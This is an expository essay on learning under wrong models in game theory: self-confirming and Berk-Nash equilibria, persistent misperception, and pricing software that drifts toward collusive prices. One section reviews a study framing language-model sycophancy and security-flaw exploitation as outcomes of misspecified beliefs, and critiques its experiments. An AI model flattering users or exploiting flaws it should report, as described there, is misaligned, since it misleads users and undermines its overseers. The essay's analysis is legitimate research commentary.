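Even in a two-player zero-sum game, players can earn their equilibrium payoffs while one of them has an exploitable strategy. Suppose player 1 can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue, after which player 2 chooses between winning 1 and losing 1. Because of a flaw in its learning, player 2 plans to choose the loss. Player 1 assumes that player 2 would choose the win, and stops. Both earn the value of the game, as in a Nash equilibrium, but player 2's strategy has an exploitability of 1. Because player 1 always stops, no number of games between them would reveal the flaw. A program trained by self-play can have similar flaws.

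### How much experimentation is enough

The entrant could discover that its belief is wrong by entering once. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the incumbent always fights and a 10% chance that it always shares, so entering once would reveal which is true. If $N$ rounds remain, entering now and continuing only if the incumbent shares earns $0.1 \times 2N - 0.9$ on average. This is positive once $N$ is at least 5, so an entrant that expects to play that many rounds should try entering, even though it should stay out if it cares only about the next round.

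Fudenberg and Levine prove a general version of this in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993). They model players who live for a limited time, meet random opponents and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If lifetimes are long and the players are very patient, steady-state play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

Patience helps only above a threshold. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper simulates a player with a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that pays either +1 or −1. The new option earns 0.2 on average, but the player initially expects −0.2. If each round matters half as much as the one before, the player never tries the new option. If each round matters 90% as much, the player tries it and chooses it about half the time, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. A more pessimistic player, who expects −0.5 from an option that earns 0.5 on average, never tries it at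 either level of patience.

Even very patient players can keep harmful false beliefs. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) describes a game in which three players move in turn, and each can stop or pass. A player who stops receives 1 and the others receive nothing. If all three pass, everyone receives 2. Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly expects player 3 to stop, so plans to stop first. Player 1 therefore stops immediately.

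Player 1 can experiment by passing, but will learn only that player 2 then stops. Player 2 has the false belief but rarely gets a turn, so experimenting would mean giving up a point now for knowledge that player 2 could seldom use. The result is a Nash equilibrium that leaves all three players worse off than if they had all passed. Patient players learn what happens one step off the equilibrium path, but they can keep false beliefs about what happens two steps off.

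The same paper uses this idea to explain a law in the Code of Hammurabi that required an accused person to jump into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took the house; if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The law relied on a belief that rivers drown the guilty more often than the innocent. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would have been easier to use, but young people would have tested it by committing a few crimes. False accusers can test the belief about the river only after a crime has occurred, and if crime is rare, they have little reason to experiment.

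Experiments can also mislead if they change only one thing at a time. In another example from Fudenberg and Levine, an international agency wants two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Each unit of investment is worth 3 in total under a monopoly and 4 under competition, and investors would invest in either case. Occasionally one country refuses to grant a monopoly, and its investors move to the other country. The agency sees in its data that refusing drives all investment away, even though abolishing both monopolies would raise the total value.

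Ordinary variation can sometimes expose a wrong belief without deliberate experiments. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that firms could long hold a false belief that any price change would reduce their profits, because firms often make small price changes and see the results. A player can also learn by reasoning about the opponent's payoffs. An entrant who knew that the incumbent earns 2 by sharing and 0 by fighting could predict, without entering, that it would share. Dekel and colleagues build this reasoning into a stricter concept, *rationalizable* self-confirming equilibrium, but the reasoning works only if the player knows the opponent's payoffs.

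### Exploring against an adversary

These results on patience assume that opponents don't try to influence what a learner concludes. Fudenberg and Levine justify this by supposing that players meet at random in a large population, so nobody gains by influencing someone they are unlikely to meet again. But an incumbent who faces the same entrant every round has a reason to do so. Fighting the first entry lowers its payoff by 2, but it gains 2 in every later round in which the entrant stays out. If one fight scares the entrant off, fighting leaves the incumbent better off whenever at least two more rounds remain. The entrant loses 1 on its experiment and becomes more convinced that entry is never profitable.

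Exploration also makes a player easier to exploit. Suppose a player in a zero-sum game normally uses an equilibrium strategy $x^*$, but tries some other strategy $x'$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Since $x^*$ never earns less than the value of the game, the exploitability of the mixture satisfies

$$e\big((1-\varepsilon)x^* + \varepsilon x'\big) \le \varepsilon\, e(x').$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who plays paper in a random 5% of rounds and mixes evenly in the rest can lose up to 0.05 a round on average to an opponent who knows this. That is a small loss to accept for useful information. But a large game has very many untested positions, and an adaptive opponent may fix a weakness as soon as the learner has taken the losses needed to find it.

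### Players who distrust their own models

A player who knows that its opponent model may be wrong could allow for this when choosing a strategy. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, studies the resting points of such players. Each player has one or more conjectures about how the others act. Every conjecture has to fit the feedback that the player receives, but the player treats it only as an approximation. Given a conjecture $q$, the player scores an action $a$ by

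$$V(a) = \min_{\mu}\,\{\,U(a,\mu) + c(\mu, q)\,\}.$$

Here $U(a,\mu)$ is the expected payoff if the others follow $\mu$, and $c(\mu,q)$ is a penalty that is zero when $\mu$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. The player in effect imagines the worst plausible opponents, and a smaller penalty means more distrust of the conjecture. Players with several conjectures combine the scores using another rule.

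Formenti proves that giving players more informative feedback, with nothing else changed, can eliminate equilibria but cannot create new ones. For example, an entrant who could read about price wars in similar markets might discover that they never happen. If feedback reveals everyone's actions, only correct conjectures remain.

Greater caution is less reliable, as Formenti shows with this game. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

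| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Safe | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 believes this, and the penalty is the squared change in the probability of left. If $p$ is the probability of left that player 1 imagines, the risky action's score is the minimum of $p + (p - 0.5)^2$. That minimum is 0.25, reached at $p = 0$, while the safe action scores 0.5. Player 1 is no longer willing to choose the risky action half the time, so this equilibrium is excluded even though player 1's belief is correct. Ordinary self-confirming equilibrium never excludes a Nash equilibrium.

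The game also has an equilibrium in which player 1 always chooses risky, player 2 always chooses left, and each receives 1. With the same penalty, risky scores 0.75 and the equilibrium still holds. If player 1 becomes more cautious and the penalty falls to a quarter of its size, the score falls to 0.25. Player 1 then prefers a safe 0.5 to risky, even though risky has given it 1 in every round.

Battigalli and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that more caution adds equilibria. Their players worry about which conjecture is right but trust that one of them is. Caution then makes untested actions look worse, while the familiar action keeps its known payoff, so a cautious entrant is more likely to stay out. Formenti's players also doubt their forecasts for the familiar action. The earlier result returns if players can observe their own payoffs and, when evaluating an action, consider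 only errors that feedback from that action couldn't reveal.

The second half of the example also depends on the choice of penalty. The squared penalty lets player 1 worry about player 2 choosing right, an action that player 2 never takes. Formenti proves that if the penalty rules out actions that have zero probability under the conjecture, every Nash equilibrium without randomisation survives. The mixed equilibrium in this game still may not survive.

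Formenti doesn't model how players learn, and assumes they have already settled on conjectures that match their feedback exactly. A player whose model is too simple to match the feedback exactly can at best settle on the closest fit, which is the case Berk-Nash equilibrium describes.

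## Best-fitting models that leave out the truth

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player is convinced that nobody plays scissors more than 20% of the time, but otherwise learns from every round. The player faces the opponent from the running example, who plays rock 0.30, paper 0.30 and scissors 0.40. The player's estimate settles at rock 0.40, paper 0.40 and scissors 0.20, and watching more rounds doesn't correct it. Scissors stays at the cap, and rock and paper split the rest equally because the opponent plays them equally often. Paper seems to earn 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 a round against that estimate, but its real payoff is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10.

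An opponent that adapts will answer constant paper with constant scissors, so the player sees only scissors. The closest estimate under the cap still gives scissors a probability of 0.20. If the player has no reason to think rock more likely than paper, each gets 0.40, and paper still looks best. Both players now stick to their strategies, and the player loses a point every round from then on, even though the game's value is zero.

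Esponda and Pouzo (2016) give the general definition of such resting points in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. The equilibrium is named after John Nash and R. H. Berk, a statistician who in 1966 worked out where Bayesian beliefs end up when the model is wrong.

### The definition

Esponda and Pouzo separate the real game from the players' models of it. The *objective game* consists of the actual chance events, the available actions, what each player observes afterwards and the payoffs. Each player has a set of candidate models. A candidate, labelled $\theta$, gives a probability for everything the player might observe after each of its own actions. It may describe opponents, customers or anything else that affects those observations. The player's model is misspecified if no candidate matches the truth.

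The next ingredient is a measure of fit. Let $\sigma$ be the strategies that everyone uses, and $\sigma_i(x)$ the probability that player $i$ takes action $x$. Let $Q_\sigma(y \mid x)$ be the true probability that player $i$ then observes $y$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability under candidate $\theta$. Leaving out private signals, the misfit of $\theta$ is

$$K_i(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma_i(x)\sum_y Q_\sigma(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{Q_\sigma(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

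The inner sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical, and large if the candidate gives a low probability to something that happens often. The outer sum weights each action by how often the player takes it, so errors about actions the player never takes don't count against a candidate.

The strategies $\sigma$ are a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if each player $i$ has a belief, a probability distribution over its candidates, such that:

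1. every action that player $i$ uses earns the most possible if the belief is true;
2. the belief gives positive probability only to candidates with the smallest misfit $K_i(\sigma,\theta)$.

Nash equilibrium has the same first condition, but its second requires correct beliefs. Constant paper against constant scissors meets both Berk-Nash conditions. The opponent's belief is correct, and the capped player's belief fits as well as the cap allows.

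The divergence is the right measure because it determines which candidate Bayes' rule comes to favour. For the original opponent, the estimate (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) has a divergence from the truth of 0.1046, and the slightly worse estimate (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) has a divergence of 0.1094. After $n$ rounds, the odds in favour of the first have typically grown by a factor of $e^{n \times 0.0047}$, which is about 110 after 1,000 rounds. More data makes the player more confident in the best available candidate, even though that candidate is wrong.

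Players in this theory use Bayes' rule to compare candidate models with one another, but they never test the overall fit. A player who did would soon notice a problem, because the best capped estimate gives twenty scissors in a row a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion.

### How behaviour changes the best fit

In the capped example, the best fit depends on what the opponent does. It can also depend on the player's own behaviour, even when there is no opponent. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who charges either 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller assumes that sales equal $a - b \times \text{price}$ plus noise. Assuming a straight line is harmless here, because a line can fit any two points. But the seller considers only values of $a$ from 33 to 40 and of $b$ from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the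 correct values, $a = 42$ and $b = 4$.

The noise is normal, so the misfit is half the squared error in predicted sales, weighted by how often the seller charges each price. The best-fitting line therefore moves with the seller's pricing:

| Share of rounds at the high price | Best-fitting $a$ and $b$ | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
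| 1/36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 1/10 | 40 and 3.5 | 66 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 39 and 3.5 | 64 | 40 |

A seller who always charges 2 comes to believe that 10 would earn more, but a seller who often charges 10 learns that 10 earns less than 2. Always charging the same price therefore cannot be an equilibrium, and the only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to charge 10 in one round out of 36 and 2 in the rest.

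At that point the seller expects 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high price, but the true figures are 34 and 2. Its actual revenue still averages (35 × 68 + 20)/36 = 66.7 a round, which is what it expects. The seller could therefore never detect the error from its total revenue, although it could earn 1.3 more a round by always charging 2.

### What the theorems guarantee

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game that meets three conditions has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. Each set of candidates must be closed and bounded, and predictions must vary continuously across it. Any candidate that rules out a possible event must also have other candidates arbitrarily close to it that rule out no possible event.

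Without the third condition, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose action A actually succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time, but an agent considers only two models. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three quarters of the time. In the second, both succeed a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the payoffs make A the better choice under the first model and B the better choice under the second. If the agent always chooses B, the first model fits best, so the agent prefers A. If the agent chooses A with any positive probability, A sometimes succeeds, which the first model rules out, so the agent must believe the second model and prefer B. Since the agent prefers to deviate in both cases, there is no equilibrium.

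The main theorem is about players who learn as they repeat the game. They update by Bayes' rule from a prior that covers all their candidates, choose what is best for the current round, and assume that their environment is not changing. Small random shocks to payoffs ensure that a slight change in belief changes the probability of each action only slightly. Under these assumptions, if behaviour converges to some $\sigma$ with positive probability, then $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with shocks. The result extends to players who plan ahead, provided that all the best-fitting candidates predict the same consequences for the actions the player takes, a condition called *weak identification*.

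Behaviour need not converge. Nash equilibrium is a special case of Berk-Nash equilibrium, and economists have long known of games in which learning players cycle forever. The theorem also does not imply that players can reach every Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove a partial converse. Under weak identification, players can converge to any given equilibrium if they start from suitable priors and make small optimisation mistakes that fade over time. In the proof, the players start out convinced that the equilibrium is right and abandon it only on strong evidence, which never comes. There is no such guarantee for players who optimise exactly.

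The theorem is therefore most useful for ruling out outcomes. If a pattern of play is not a Berk-Nash equilibrium, learners of this kind can't settle on it. Even this use is limited, because the theorem assumes a stable environment, and that assumption is false when an opponent deliberately shapes what the player observes.

### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases

If some candidate matches the truth exactly, its misfit is zero, so every best-fitting candidate must also be right about the results of the actions the player takes. Any remaining error concerns untried actions. Esponda and Pouzo show that the equilibrium is then self-confirming, as with the entrant who never tests the threat of a price war. If the best-fitting candidates also agree about the untried actions, no error remains and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. When the model is misspecified, so that no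 candidate matches the truth, the player can also be wrong about results they regularly see.

A model based on a false theory isn't always misspecified in this sense. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, but the government thinks all inflation does. As long as the public's expectations don't change, the government's equation can match the data exactly, so its equilibrium policy is the same as if it understood the economy.

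A misspecified model can be harmless if it is right about what matters for the decision. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who both wrongly think that their marginal tax rate, the tax on one extra unit of income, is the same at every income. Suppose income equals effort $x$ plus noise, the tax on income $z$ is $z^2/4$, and effort costs $x^2/4$. The best effort is 1. The first worker fits a straight line with an intercept relating tax to income, which gets the average marginal rate right at the worker's usual income, and so chooses the best effort. The second fits a line through zero, mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate, and chooses 4/3. Apart from the effect of noise, the second worker's payoff is 0.44 instead of 0.50.

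### A wrong equilibrium when the prior admits the truth

Adding the truth to the set of candidates doesn't guarantee that a player finds it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a learner who observes $y = \alpha + \beta x + \text{noise}$ after each choice of $x$. The learner has a normal prior that covers every possible $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

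In the main example, a firm chooses an advertising level $x$, which costs $x^2/2$ and produces average sales of $\alpha + \beta x$. The firm maximises each period's expected profit, so it sets $x$ equal to its current estimate of $\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10. The firm should choose 10 and earn 110 − 50 = 60. If it instead believes that $\alpha$ is 26 and $\beta$ is 8, it chooses 8 and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. True average sales at that level are also 10 + 80 = 90, so nothing surprises the firm, and it earns 90 − 32 = 58.

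An untested belief of this kind can persist even though the firm never quite stops experimenting. Random variation in sales keeps changing its estimate of the slope, and each change alters its advertising. Kaji and colleagues show why these changes don't eventually reveal both numbers, as data from two different advertising levels would. Data is informative about the slope only if the firm departs from its average past level. A small departure yields little information, so the estimate moves only slightly, and so does the next departure. Noise therefore multiplies the gap between the firm's advertising and its past average by a random factor that averages about 1. Repeated multiplication by such a factor shrinks the gap, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original amount. The gap shrinks so fast that the total information about the slope stays finite, however long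 the firm continues.

They prove this for any rule that meets two conditions. The action must vary smoothly with beliefs near certainty. It must also change when the learner revises the slope and intercept together without changing the predicted outcome at the current action. Under such a rule, the learner has no chance of learning the truth, except at parameter values that have zero probability under the prior. The advertising firm ends up with a wrong slope with probability one. A second theorem shows that if the prior is concentrated closely enough around a particular wrong equilibrium, the learner stays near it with probability as close to one as desired.

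Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers for 5,000 periods, all starting with the same prior, centred on the truth. By the end, 56% overestimated the intercept, giving advertising too little credit, and 44% underestimated it, depending only on luck in the early data.

The first theorem doesn't show how large the errors are. In the example, the lost profit is half the squared error in the slope, so a small error costs almost nothing. The error is also easy to correct, because a firm that kept varying its advertising at random, by an amount that didn't shrink, would learn the slope.

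### Optimism that the other player doesn't know about

Small errors can grow when two misspecified players learn from an outcome they both affect. *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2023) considers two producers who damage a shared environment. Its quality is $a - \theta(x_1 + x_2)$ plus noise, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts they produce. The producers see the quality but not each other's output. They know that the damage rate $\theta$ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, but not that it is 0.8. Given their payoffs, each producer's best output is 1 minus its estimate of $\theta$.

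Producer 1 knows the baseline quality $a$, while producer 2 slightly overestimates it. If both know that they disagree, the error stays small. Producer 1 learns the correct damage rate $\theta$. Producer 2 finds the environment worse than expected and attributes this to a higher $\theta$. If it overestimates $a$ by 0.01, its estimate of $\theta$ settles at about 0.827, and halving the overestimate of $a$ roughly halves the error in $\theta$.

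Suppose each producer wrongly assumes the other shares its view. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that for any sufficiently small positive amount of optimism, the two beliefs almost surely end at opposite extremes, one at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. With no optimism, both producers learn the truth.

Leaving optimism aside, suppose that producer 1's estimate is 0.81 and producer 2's is 0.79. They produce 0.19 and 0.21, so total output is 0.40 and the damage is 0.32. Producer 1 assumes that the other also produced 0.19, so it attributes the damage to a total of 0.38 and infers a rate of 0.32/0.38 = 0.84. Producer 2 assumes a total of 0.42 and infers 0.76. Their estimates differed by 0.02, but the rates they infer from the same data differ by 0.08. Without any optimism, their estimates would stay equal, because both producers start with the same prior, see the same data and reason identically. Once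 the estimates differ even slightly, learning widens the gap.

This instability depends on the belief and the truth having opposite effects on the outcome. A higher damage rate makes the environment worse, while a higher estimate of that rate leads a producer to cut output, which improves the environment. Murooka and Yamamoto argue that team production and competition between firms that choose quantities can have the same structure. If the producers could observe each other's output, they would see at once that their assumption was wrong.

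### When a wrong model earns more

A wrong model can also be an advantage in a game, because other players respond to it. In this game player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Player 1 earns one point more from Top than from Bottom, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 knows this, it chooses Top, player 2 responds with Left, and player 1 receives 2. If player 1 instead thinks that its payoff depends only on its own action, and that Top earns 2 and Bottom earns 3, it chooses Bottom. Player 2 then responds with Right, and player 1 receives 3, as it expected.

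If player 1's candidate models also include the true payoffs, a single round of Top while player 2 is still choosing Right gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and refutes the old belief. Player 1 then switches to Top for good, player 2 moves to Left, and player 1's payoff drops from 3 to 2. Including the truth therefore leads to a worse equilibrium for player 1. Learning the truth can't lower a player's payoff when nobody else reacts, but here player 2 reacts to what player 1 has learned.

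He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, ask when players with such errors could spread through a population whose other members have correct models. Players meet in pairs, can tell which group the other belongs to, and play one of several possible games. Groups grow or shrink according to their real payoffs. In one part of their argument, He and Libgober construct the most successful possible invader. Its error is an "illusion of control", the belief that only one's own action matters, which resembles player 1's error.

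They also find conditions under which an invader can succeed only if it learns. Suppose that half the time the players face a different game, in which Top gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and Bottom gives −2, whatever player 2 does. A player with a correct model averages 1.5 across the two games. A player with a fixed belief that Bottom is best averages 0.5. A player who suffers from the illusion of control, but learns from its payoffs which game it is in, plays Bottom in the original game and Top in the other, and averages 2.

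A misspecified group's success can also depend on how common it is. He and Libgober describe cases where such a group does worse than the majority while it is rare, even when both face the same type of opponent, but does better once it is common. Its members then learn mostly from playing each other, and that data can lead them to more profitable beliefs. A trial with a few such agents could therefore poorly predict how they would do in large numbers.

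None of these advantages exists in a two-player zero-sum game against an opponent who responds optimally, because no strategy can then earn more than the value of the game.

### Language models as misspecified learners

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive. They argue that these behaviors are rational responses to a misspecified model of the world, and that changing the rewards may therefore not stop them.

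Their model of *sycophancy*, agreeing with users who are wrong, has two actions. Agreeing earns a reward with probability $p_S$ and honestly correcting the user earns one with probability $p_H$. The learner assumes that these probabilities add up to 1: if agreeing succeeds with probability $\theta$, honesty must succeed with probability $1-\theta$. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of rounds, its best-fitting estimate is

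$$\theta^* = \pi p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever this exceeds one half. The consequences differ from those of a correct model:

| Chances of reward | Learner who assumes they add up to 1 | Learner with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Only honesty above 1/2 | Honesty | Honesty |
| Only agreeing above 1/2 | Agreeing | Agreeing |
| Both above 1/2 | Either can last | Whichever earns more |
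| Both below 1/2 | Each action makes the other look better | Whichever earns more |

For example, suppose agreeing succeeds 60% of the time and honesty 90%. A learner that always agrees estimates $\theta$ at 0.6, infers that honesty would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If agreeing instead succeeds 20% of the time and honesty 40%, a learner that always agrees infers that honesty would succeed 80% of the time, while one that is always honest infers that agreeing would succeed 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues predict that the learner will alternate between the two actions. They find no equilibrium in this region, but they consider only equilibria in which the learner always takes the same action. There is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in which the learner agrees a quarter of the time, because this gives an estimate of one half, which makes both actions equally attractive.

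Xu and colleagues ran two experiments, without any training, on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each of 50 rounds, the model chose an action from a prompt that listed its last ten actions and rewards. In the first experiment, users stated falsehoods, such as that the earth is flat, and the researchers prompted the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by agreeing or correcting. They tested a ten-by-ten grid of reward probabilities, with ten runs for each combination, and measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched actions near the end.

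The models nearly always corrected the user when only honesty had a good chance of reward, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. Results varied widely when both had a high chance or both had a low one, and the models switched most when both were low. Xu and colleagues conclude that correct models cannot explain these results.

The evidence is much weaker than that. A correct model also predicts the first two results. When both chances are high, agreeing is the better action in about half of the grid and honesty is better in the other half, so even a perfectly informed player's results would vary widely across that region. Frequent switching also has a simpler explanation. A player with no model of the rewards who repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure switches in about 69% of rounds when the chances are 20% and 40%, but in only 20% when both are 80%.

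Xu and colleagues also did not measure the belief that is supposed to cause the behaviour. They could have asked each model, after a run of rewards for agreeing, how likely a correction was to earn a reward. If the model assumes that the chance of a reward for agreeing and the chance of a reward for correcting add up to 1, its answer should fall as the rewards for agreeing accumulate. A model that had merely never tried a correction would have no reason to lower its estimate.

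The second experiment concerned deception. Reporting a security flaw always earned 10, while exploiting it earned 100, or lost 100 if the model was caught. Exploiting is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues' theory implies that a learner will keep exploiting whatever happens if its estimate of that chance can never reach 45%, and will never exploit if its estimate can never fall below 45%. The first case is like that of the rock-paper-scissors player with the cap, who keeps playing paper.

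These limits were set in the prompt. One group of models was told that it put the risk below 10% and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". Another was told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. The first group exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when detection was certain, and the second almost never did, even when there was no risk. This shows that the models followed instructions about what to believe. It doesn't show that language models have such fixed limits without those instructions, or that training could install them.

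A third group of models had to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. They exploited the flaw at intermediate rates, and did so less often as the real risk rose. The theory allows both actions to persist in this case, so almost any rate would have been consistent with it.

Xu and colleagues propose making models safe by giving them pessimistic beliefs that no evidence can change. Under their own payoffs, when the real risk is zero, the pessimistic model earns 10 a round instead of 100, and its mistaken belief is never corrected, as with the entrant who stays out of the market. The action it avoids in this game is an exploit, so the loss may be welcome, but the same fixed belief about a harmless action would be just as permanent.

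## Sellers whose pricing models leave out their rivals

Firms that price with software often use it to estimate a demand curve from their own records, relating a product's price to its sales. Sales also depend on rivals' prices, but many of these programs leave those out because the firm can't observe them in time or prefers a simpler model. The model is then misspecified, but prices can still settle as the programs learn, sometimes at levels that benefit the sellers and harm their customers, who are not players in the game.

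### Two sellers who ignore each other

Suppose two sellers have no costs. If they charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller 1 sells $q_1 = 10 - 2p_1 + p_2$ units a round, and seller 2 sells $q_2 = 10 - 2p_2 + p_1$. Each seller ignores the other's price and believes it sells $a - bp$ units at price $p$. It is certain of the slope $b$ and learns only the intercept $a$.

After charging $p_1$ and selling $q_1$, seller 1 infers that $a = q_1 + bp_1$. It then charges $a/(2b)$, the price that maximises $p(a - bp)$. Its price stops changing when $2bp_1 = q_1 + bp_1$, which simplifies to

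$$bp_1 = q_1 = 10 - 2p_1 + p_2.$$

If both sellers assume the same slope, they end up at the same price $p$, so $bp = 10 - p$ and

$$p = \frac{10}{1+b}.$$

The table's last column gives the buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for their purchases and what they paid. When both products sell at price $p$, the total surplus is $(10-p)^2$.

| Slope both sellers assume | Price | Profit of each seller | Buyers' surplus |
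|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 3.33 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 64 |

If each seller's model has the correct slope, leaving out the rival does no harm, because the learned intercept absorbs the effect of the rival's price. Both sellers reach the Nash price of 3.33.

If both assume a slope of 1, they underestimate how much customers care about price. They charge 5, the price that maximises their joint profit. Compared with the Nash price, each seller gains 2.8 a round and buyers lose 19.4. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and neither seller sees a problem in its records, because each expects to sell 5 units and does. Either seller could raise its profit to 28.1 by cutting its price to 3.75 while the other stayed at 5, but its model predicts that the cut would reduce its profit to 23.4.

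A shared error in the other direction helps buyers. Sellers who assume a slope of 4 undercut each other until the price reaches 2, and each earns 16.

Suppose seller 1 assumes a slope of 1 and seller 2 assumes the correct slope of 2. The two resting conditions are $3p_1 - p_2 = 10$ and $4p_2 - p_1 = 10$, so seller 1 charges 4.55 and seller 2 charges 3.64. Seller 1 earns 20.7, less than at the Nash price, while seller 2 earns 26.4, more than it would if both sellers assumed a slope of 1. In the next table, seller 1's profit comes first.

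| | Seller 2 assumes 1 | Seller 2 assumes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 assumes 1 | 25, 25 | 20.7, 26.4 |
| Seller 1 assumes 2 | 26.4, 20.7 | 22.2, 22.2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller does better with the correct slope whatever the other assumes, but both do better if both are wrong than if both are right.

However, a smaller one-sided error can raise the mistaken seller's profit. If seller 1 assumes a slope of 1.75, it charges slightly more than the Nash price, and seller 2 responds by raising its price a little too. Seller 1 then earns 22.3 and seller 2 earns 23.0. As in He and Libgober's games, the mistaken player gains because of how the other responds.

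### How prices that move together mislead sellers

Sellers can learn the incorrect slope of 1 from data. If both always charge the same price $p$, each seller's sales are $10 - 2p + p = 10 - p$. This estimate is correct when both prices change together, but a seller who uses it to choose its own price wrongly assumes that its sales will respond the same way when only its own price changes. If the rival's price has tended to rise by $m$ whenever the seller's own price rose by 1, the seller estimates a slope of $2 - m$. Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*.

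*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) traces economists' study of this mistake to Alan Kirman, who in 1975 described two sellers who don't realise that their sales depend on each other's prices. Kirman found that their estimates can settle on wrong values.

*Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) shows that the outcome depends on what the sellers already know and what they estimate. Prices can converge to the Nash price, to the price that maximises joint profit, or to one of many other values that depend on the starting point. All three outcomes occur in the running example. Sellers who know the correct slope and learn the intercept reach the Nash price of 3.33. Sellers who are certain that the intercept is 10 and learn the slope see sales of $10 - p$ whenever they charge the same price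 $p$, so they infer a slope of 1 and charge 5, which maximises joint profit.

Sellers who estimate both numbers can get stuck at many prices. Suppose both charge 4 in the first round and 6 in the second. Each sells 6 units and then 4, fits the line $10 - p$, and charges 5 from then on. Now suppose instead that one charges 2 and the other 3, and they swap prices in the second round. Each sells 9 units at the low price and 6 at the high one, fits the line $15 - 3p$, and charges 2.5. Each then sells 7.5 units, as predicted, so they stay at 2.5, below the Nash price, and earn 18.75 each.

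These histories show which prices can last, but not which are likely. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study sellers who start by setting prices randomly and independently. Each seller then repeatedly fits a line to its own past prices and sales and charges the price that looks best according to that line. Baek et al. prove that prices end up above the Nash price if the sellers' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the Nash price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices meet this condition.

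Starting below the Nash price leads to the highest prices. In the running example, suppose both sellers experiment with small variations around a price of 2. Because the experiments are independent, each seller at first estimates the correct slope of 2 and raises its price to about 3, the best response to a rival at 2. Because both prices rose together, customers look less sensitive to price, and the sellers raise their prices again. In the limit of very small experiments and a long period of pricing afterwards, prices reach 5.

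If the sellers experiment around 4 instead, both first cut their prices to 3.5. This joint cut also correlates their prices, which lowers the estimated slope until it reaches 1.5. The best price is then 4 again, and the sellers stay there.

Chance also plays a large part when the starting prices are close to the Nash price. In one set of 2,500 simulations, Baek and colleagues had two sellers experiment with prices around 0.66. The Nash price was 0.67 and the joint-profit price was 1. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest ended close to the joint-profit price.

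They also simulated a more realistic market based on apartment rents in Boston, with 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households. Each rental acted as a separate firm that ignored the others. They assumed that the observed rents were the Nash prices; rents that maximised joint profit would typically have been about 25% higher. The starting rents they tried ranged from 20% below observed rents to 30% above. For most of them, the median rent was above the Nash level after 50 rounds of experiments and 450 of pricing. In separate runs that started 20% above or below, rents exceeded the Nash level after five rounds of pricing. The simulation shows that the effect doesn't depend on straight-line demand or identical sellers. It isn't evidence that Boston landlords use such programs.

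### Algorithms that fit no demand curve

A program can make the same mistake without estimating a slope. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers who each set prices with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. The algorithm records the average profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. This method reliably finds the best price for a seller without rivals, but it is misspecified when there is a rival, because it treats the effect of the rival's price as random noise.

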